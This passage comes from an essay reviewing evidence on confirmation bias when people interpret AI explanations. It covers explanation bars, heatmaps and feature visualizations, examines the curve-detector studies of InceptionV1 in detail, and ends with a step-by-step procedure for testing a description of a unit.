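| Characteristic | Average contribution shown by the bars | Change in weight while the bars were visible, relative to people without bars | Change in weight from before to after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | 0.13 | +7.9 | +5.2 |
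| Patience | 0.07 | +3.9 | +2.1 |
| Gender | 0.07 | +4.9 | +2.7 |
| Agreeableness | 0.03 | −4.7 | No detectable change |

At the start, agreeableness was among the characteristics that influenced participants most, although the bars showed that it had little effect on the computer's output. Participants relied on it less while they could see the bars, then relied on it as before once the bars were gone. When the bars supported something participants already believed, the change lasted. Bauer and colleagues interpret this difference as confirmation bias.

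This design measured beliefs before and after the explanations, through behavior that cost participants money. But Bauer and colleagues did not assign supporting and opposing explanations at random. The supporting explanations were long bars for competitiveness, patience and gender, while the opposing ones were short bars for agreeableness, which are easier to overlook and forget. Participants did give up one belief, since they gave less weight to openness after seeing short bars for it. Bauer and colleagues reply that this belief had been weaker, which may be right, but an unbiased reader also holds on to strong beliefs longer. Evidence that favors the opposite view by three to one lowers 60 percent confidence to 33 percent, but lowers 95 percent confidence only to 86 percent.

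A more direct check compared people who had ranked agreeableness first with those who had not. Under confirmation bias, the bars should have influenced the first group less. The estimated difference was in that direction but was not significant. Trust also mattered. People who thought the computer was right less than 75 percent of the time revised almost nothing except their view of openness, which is reasonable if they doubted the source. The study makes confirmation bias plausible but does not rule out these other explanations.

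Experiments with medical staff have a similar gap. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Wysocki and colleagues on admitting or discharging cancer patients with COVID-19. Participants used explanations to justify their first decision but did not abandon it when the explanations contradicted it. The paper also describes a study by Rosenbacke in which almost no physicians changed a wrong diagnosis of ear infection risk after the computer had made the same mistake. These cases accounted for two thirds of all errors. They are dangerous for patients, but a doctor has no reason to reconsider when a second opinion agrees. To demonstrate bias, a study would have to show that equally strong disagreement moved doctors less than it should.

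In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task while seeing a computer's estimate, which came without an explanation. When that estimate was close to a wrong first judgment, their final answers followed it more closely. This closeness alone is hard to interpret, because an expert can end nearer to the computer's estimate without giving it more weight. For example, an expert who first says 40 percent and always settles halfway between her figure and the computer's ends 2 points from the computer's estimate if it is 44, but 15 points from it if it is 70. Rosbach and colleagues also report that experts weighted agreeing and disagreeing advice differently, which is better evidence of confirmation bias. Time pressure made experts rely on the computer more but weakened the link with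 their first judgment, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

### Newer experiments and a rival account

Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) could change their answer after seeing a computer's suggestion and an explanation for it. When they were wrong and the computer was right, they kept their answer about half the time. People with experience of AI switched 47.1 percent of the time, and people without it switched 51.0 percent. Incorrect suggestions misled 32.3 percent of the experienced participants and 40.2 percent of the inexperienced. People who are generally unsure whether to believe a computer would behave in much the same way. The switching rates cover only disagreement, and measuring confirmation bias would also require knowing how much agreement strengthened people's beliefs.

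*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) supplies that missing half for advice without explanations. The experiment collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs, each recorded before and after a computer recommended the answer "Over 21" or "Under 21". People who already held a strong belief hardly changed it when the computer agreed and changed it much more when the computer disagreed. An even-handed person would also move further after disagreement, so this pattern need not be the reverse of confirmation bias. For example, someone who is 95 percent confident and considers the advice three-to-one evidence should rise by about 3 points if it agrees or fall by about 9 if it disagrees. The results show that people don't simply ignore contradiction, but an average change in percentage points doesn't show whether they give it too little weight.

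Belief can also shape how someone reads an explanation without any favoritism. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people first assume the computer sees things as they do, then compare its explanation with the one they would have given. Formally, for a category c, a photograph x and a heatmap e:

P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) × exp(−λ × [1 − similarity])

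P(c | x) is the person's estimate, before seeing the heatmap, of the probability that the computer chose c. The similarity measures how closely the heatmap matches the one the person would draw for c, and λ sets how strongly a mismatch counts.

Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that a network labeled a photograph "toaster" rather than "quill". The heatmap has a similarity of 0.9 to the one they would draw for "quill" and 0.4 to the one they would draw for "toaster". If λ is set to 5 for illustration, the heatmap favors "quill" by about 12 to 1, and their confidence in "toaster" drops to 25 percent.

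To test the theory, Yang and colleagues measured starting beliefs in a group that saw no heatmaps and had other people outline the areas they considered important. The formula's predictions for 89 photographs correlated at 0.86 with the answers of people who saw the heatmaps. A single rule that treats supporting and opposing heatmaps alike can therefore account for much of how people respond. The rule could still miss a bias, because the researchers worked with group averages and did not test a version that gave supporting heatmaps extra weight.

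An earlier experiment also found that explanations can draw people away from their own beliefs. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), people who saw heatmaps were less likely to assume that the network had labeled a photograph correctly. This made them better at predicting the network's label when it was wrong and worse when it was right. Confirmation bias would have kept their predictions closer to what they saw in the photograph.

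### From single decisions to units

A heatmap explains one decision about one photograph, and someone can usually check whether that decision was correct, for example whether a bird labeled a sparrow was a sparrow. Researchers use a feature visualization to describe what a unit does in general, and nobody knows the correct description for most units inside a network. Kim and colleagues left explanations of network parts out of HIVE because they wanted to study decisions made with a computer's help. Kaur and colleagues used a table of data about people rather than images. The percentages from these studies therefore don't apply to feature visualizations, though some of the causes might.

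Confirmation bias may be stronger with feature visualizations. A heatmap marks a place in a recognizable photograph, while a viewer of a feature visualization has to decide what the shapes are, so expectations can influence the interpretation more. The viewer also writes the description and often chooses the next test, as Wason's participants did. Without a known answer to check against, a wrong description may go uncorrected.

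Researchers may also bring expectations to their choice of method. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, a 2024 study of heatmaps over text, reports that while choosing which heatmaps to use, the researchers had judged one to be good when it highlighted the words they would have highlighted themselves. The paper calls this "explanation confirmation bias". Someone comparing ways to make feature visualizations could easily do the same and prefer whichever method produces the most convincing image of a dog for a dog detector.

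There are also reasons to expect less bias with feature visualizations. HIVE's participants accepted a claim the computer had made, but a feature visualization comes with no claim, at least until someone adds a label. Feature visualizations also look strange, which may make readers cautious. When Gale and colleagues asked people whether 100 images for a unit inside AlexNet had an object in common, most answers were no. Researchers can also check a description against the network with a few new pictures, which is much easier than finding out whether a borrower would have repaid a loan.

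The strength of confirmation bias depends largely on how strongly the reader already believes something. Crowdworkers who see a unit for the first time have little reason to defend any belief about it, and people in the investment game did revise a weak belief. A researcher who has spent weeks on a theory that requires one unit to detect dogs has more reason to defend that belief, so experiments with crowdworkers could easily miss a bias that affects researchers.

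## Case reports from research practice

Researchers can bias feature visualizations before anyone interprets them. They choose how to generate the images and which units to publish, and both choices may favor pictures that look meaningful. There seem to be no controlled studies of how often this leads to wrong descriptions, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

### Adjusting the method until the images make sense

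An undated essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that feature visualization involves two levels of trial and error. A program adjusts the pixels to raise a unit's activation, and researchers adjust the program, keeping changes that make the images easier to understand. The researchers therefore select for images that make sense to people, even though the program's formula has no term for this.

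The essay compares this with the difference between confirmatory and exploratory analysis in psychology. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers choose their method before they see any results, while in an exploratory analysis they try different methods. Exploratory analysis is good for finding hypotheses but poor for testing them, because someone who tries enough methods will probably get an impressive result by chance. In the comparison with feature visualization, the data correspond to the network, the statistical analysis to the procedure for generating images, and the threshold for statistical significance to the researcher's feeling that an image makes sense.

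Suppose a unit has nothing to do with dogs, but each way of setting up the visualization has a 5 percent chance of producing an image that looks like a dog. If a researcher tries 20 setups and their results are independent, the chance of getting at least one such image is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real setups are similar to each other, so their results are not independent and the chance would usually be lower. But a reader who sees only the published image can't tell how many others the researcher rejected.

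The essay also warns against concluding that a network is understandable because its feature visualizations are. This seems right, since researchers would have kept adjusting the method if its images had made no sense.

However, there are good reasons for much of this tuning. According to *Feature Visualization*, the fine patterns that dominate untuned images activate units in ways "that don't occur in real life". If photographs never contain such patterns, a reader who wants to predict how units respond to photographs loses nothing when tuning removes them. According to the essay, though, nobody has conclusively shown this.

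The risk of confirmation bias also depends on whether researchers tune the method as a whole or separately for each unit. Most images in *Feature Visualization* use the same settings, and it would be hard to find settings for a whole network that also made one particular unit look like a dog detector. Someone who adjusts the settings for each unit and judges the results by eye has more freedom to find what they expect. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used a fixed rule to set the diversity term for each unit, which left little room for this bias.

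### Choosing which units to show

A figure in Kriegeskorte's (2015) review article, *Deep Neural Networks*, shows 20 units, four from each of five layers, using a method that traces a unit's response back to the parts of a photograph that caused it. Kriegeskorte warns that the selection reflects "a theoretical bias for interpretable selectivities" and that interpretable units may be the exception. His concern applies equally to activation maximization, although he was not discussing that method.

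A few clear units are enough for a figure like this. Gale and colleagues found that viewers largely agreed they saw an object for only 4 percent of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. That layer has 256 channels, so about ten would qualify, enough for two rows of four. Borowski and colleagues found that hand-picking units had at most a small effect on how well people predicted activations, but Kriegeskorte's concern is what readers conclude about the rest of the network.

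Kriegeskorte also questions whether the units that look meaningful are essential to the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe how they trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, which is how much a unit's response varies between categories. The networks mostly performed about as well with less selectivity, and some performed better. A unit that responds much more strongly to one category than to others may therefore contribute little to the network's decisions.

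### How researchers checked the curve detectors

Researchers can compensate for tuning and selection by treating a description as a hypothesis and testing it with other methods. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is an unusually thorough example. It examines ten units in one layer of InceptionV1 whose feature visualizations show curves at different angles. The team expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

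"Curve Detectors" distinguishes four claims that someone might make by calling units in a neural network curve detectors. The first is that the units respond to curves themselves, not to something that usually accompanies them. The second is that they respond to many kinds of curve, whatever the size, color or texture. The third is that they have no other important function, and the fourth is that together they respond to curves at every orientation.

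The team began by randomly sampling photographs from the whole range of activations of a unit called 3b:379. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the feature visualization, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or at a slightly different angle. Images with activations near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arcs. This check could have refuted the description if the unit had responded to curves only at the top of its range and to something unrelated, such as fur, at moderate levels.

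The researchers might still have seen curves in these images because they knew the activations were high. To test this, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He labeled each one as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve at a very different angle, or unrelated. His labels corresponded well to the activations, but many images that activated the unit contained no curve that he could see.

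When the team traced which parts of these images had activated the unit, they found subtle curves in many of them. They suggest that 3b:379 detects curves better than people do. They may be right, but they do not describe checking the labels that had supported their hypothesis for similar mistakes. People who recheck only unwelcome results tend to find only the errors whose correction supports their view. The team could have avoided this problem by relabeling a random mix of images, again without seeing the activations.

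The unit is active in only 11 percent of cases, and usually weakly. Cammarata and colleagues acknowledge that most of the images labeled as curves would activate it weakly or not at all, and they attribute this partly to labeling errors. Even a small error rate could have a large effect. Out of 10,000 images, about 8,900 would not activate the unit. If Cammarata mistakenly saw a curve in 1 percent of those, he would record 89 false curves, which could easily outnumber the images with strong activations.

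To account for the rarity of strong activations, the team multiplied each activation by how often it occurred:

contribution = activation × probability of that activation

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the unit's total output. The researchers attribute the other 45 percent to labeling errors and noisy images that activate the unit by mistake, but a skeptic could reply that this share remains unexplained.

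To rule out that 3b:379 was a clock detector, as a reader might have concluded from the many clocks in the photographs that activated it most strongly, the researchers drew simple curves on a computer, varying their angle and radius. Some of these clock-free drawings activated the unit by as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset. Changing the color or filling in the shape made little difference, which counts against the unit responding to a particular material or kind of lighting.

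Straight edges at the right angle also activated the unit to some extent, so it might respond to any shape with such an edge. To test this, the researchers drew sharp corners and gradually rounded them into curves. The rounder the shape, the higher the strongest activation, as we would expect from a curve detector. But barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations, which no one would predict from the label "curve detector".

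In another test, the team rotated photographs that activated one of the ten units. As that unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next angle rose. This orderly shift would not be expected if the units were detecting ten different objects that happened to have curved outlines.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) adds evidence from the network's weights, which determine how strongly each unit influences units in the next layer. The curve detectors receive their main input from simpler curve and line detectors. The positive weights form the shape of a curve, and detectors for curves facing the opposite way have negative weights. If 3b:379 were a clock detector, we would expect it to depend on units that respond to clock hands or numerals. The researchers saw no sign of a second function in the weights either, though they did not understand many small weights.

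The researchers also used what they had learned about curve detectors to set the weights of artificial ones by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) shows that the artificial detectors respond to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the originals. A mismatch could have refuted the researchers' account of how the units work. However, this comparison cannot show whether the artificial detectors would also match the originals on photographs.

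The checks are not completely independent. To interpret the weights, the researchers had to know what the units in the previous layer detect, and they had learned this partly from feature visualizations. The description, the tests and the interpretation of the results also came mostly from the same people. *Zoom In* claims that a feature visualization establishes a causal link because everything in it "was added to cause the neuron to fire more". This claim is too strong, since parts of an image can change without affecting the unit. Still, drawings of bare curves are good evidence against the clock interpretation, whoever makes them. The evidence against a rare second function is weaker, as *Zoom In* acknowledges.

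### Descriptions that researchers later revised

Cammarata and colleagues say they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, but their first impression of another unit, 4a:406, would have been wrong. It looked like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responded, confusingly, at two other angles. Photographs showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The researchers now think of it as a detector for tilted circles and cite it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

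Later work also revised the description of the curve family. *Curve Detectors* had reported gaps in the angles that the ten units covered, and suggested that "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different angles, helped fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found features for some of the missing angles. One double curve unit separated mainly into three features, two for single curves and one for both. When Gorton made the autoencoder use fewer features at a time, the double feature weakened and the single ones grew stronger, which suggests that the unit combines two separate detectors. But researchers had already suspected that this unit was polysemantic, and Gorton describes the results as a very early report based on examples.

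Later work by other researchers has not overturned the original description. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) re-examines 3b:379 and shows images in which one curve activates the unit while another, elsewhere in the image, inhibits it. An image can therefore contain something the unit responds to and still produce an activation near zero. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports features in a vision transformer that each respond to curves at one angle and together cover the full range of angles. This makes it more plausible that networks commonly learn to detect curves, but it does not retest the ten units in InceptionV1.

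A description can also be right about what activates a unit but wrong about its importance. Leavitt and Morcos discuss the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a language model that distinguishes positive from negative text. It attracted a lot of attention after its discovery in 2017, but other researchers then switched it off and found that the network could detect sentiment almost as well without it. Other units may carry the same information, so this result does not show that the unit is unresponsive to sentiment.

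In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) show a unit in ResNet-18 whose most activating images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". When they tested the two concepts, the activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat. The beard description was a candidate in their own demonstration, not a published claim that the test overturned.

Clear reversals of published feature descriptions are hard to find. This could mean that the descriptions are usually right, or that few people test them after publication.

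### What Leavitt and Morcos ask of researchers

Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability research relies too much on intuition. They warn that looking at visualizations can act as a "Rorschach test" that reinforces a researcher's biases, but they did not test this claim. Fel and colleagues later gave a similar warning about confirmation bias.

They mainly demand that researchers state falsifiable hypotheses. They also ask researchers to be more skeptical the more intuitive an image feels, to show how typical their examples are, and to measure effects instead of judging them by eye. If a method is supposed to help people understand a network, researchers should test whether it does.

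An example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár shows why the most activating image may not be typical. It involves a unit that measures how probable a picture is as random noise, where medium gray is the most probable value for each pixel. The most probable picture is then a plain gray square, so a feature visualization of this unit would show gray. But noise almost never looks like that, and the pictures that activate the unit in practice would look like television static.

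Leavitt and Morcos also explain how to strengthen a hypothesis. "Selective units are the foundation of the network" is too vague to test. "We should find selective units" is testable, but finding them reveals little about what they do. A stronger hypothesis is that switching off units that respond to curves will reduce accuracy on pictures of round objects, and that the most selective units will matter most. Researchers should also state a rival prediction, such as that accuracy will fall more if they remove a combination of units that represents curves.

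Critics list several articles by Olah and colleagues among work that bases its claims only on visualization or other qualitative evidence. This criticism does not fit *Curve Detectors*, which measures responses and tests alternatives. But it does not test whether the network needs its curve detectors to classify pictures, as the stronger hypothesis requires. A reader needs that test to explain the network's decisions, though not to learn what a unit responds to.

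*Zoom In* also appeals to falsifiability, saying that a researcher who understands a group of connected units should be able to predict the effects of editing their weights. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets similar conditions for using interpretability to fix problems in a network. Researchers need to identify a stable cause, predict the effects of changing it, and decide what would count as failure. The paper argues that limitations in current methods for finding causes make this difficult.

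### A procedure for checking a description

A reader can apply these ideas to a single feature visualization in four steps. The evidence for them varies.

| Step | Evidence | What rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| Write down at least two rival descriptions before looking at more images | Nickerson reports that people often neglect how well the alternatives explain an observation | That writing the alternatives down helps people read feature visualizations |
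| Predict the unit's activations for new images from across its range | Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs | That making predictions first keeps readers from explaining away surprises |
| Include images that should not activate the unit if the favored description is right | Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based only on top examples failed to expose bad descriptions | That readers will choose difficult enough cases |
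| Count the errors for every description | Huang and colleagues found many errors in descriptions that had earned high scores on a few texts | That counting makes readers more willing to give up a favored description |

Nobody appears to have tested whether the whole procedure reduces confirmation bias. The table below shows how it could work for 3b:379 and lists the activation each description predicts.

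| New image | "Curve" | "Clock" | "Any edge at the right angle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A round clock | High | High | High |
| A plain arc at the right angle | High | Low | High |
| A square clock with no edge at the right angle | Low | High | Low |
| A straight line at the right angle | Low | Low | High |

All three descriptions predict the same result for the round clock, so it is useless as a test. The other images distinguish between the descriptions. The straight line is especially useful to someone who favors "curve", because a high activation would count against that description.

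The reader should decide in advance what counts as a high activation. Otherwise they could call a moderate value high when it supports their description and low when it doesn't. Someone else could choose the images, or the reader could classify them without seeing the activations, as in Cammarata's labeling.

A reader who guesses "high" or "low" at random for 20 images has only about a 2 percent chance of getting at least 15 right. But a description that is too narrow can easily do better than chance, so the reader should also compare it with other descriptions. If "curve" produces four errors and "any edge at the right angle" produces one, the second description is better, even though the first was right 80 percent of the time. A description that produces no errors on 20 randomly chosen images could still be wrong on up to about 14 percent of similar images, at the 95 percent confidence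 level.
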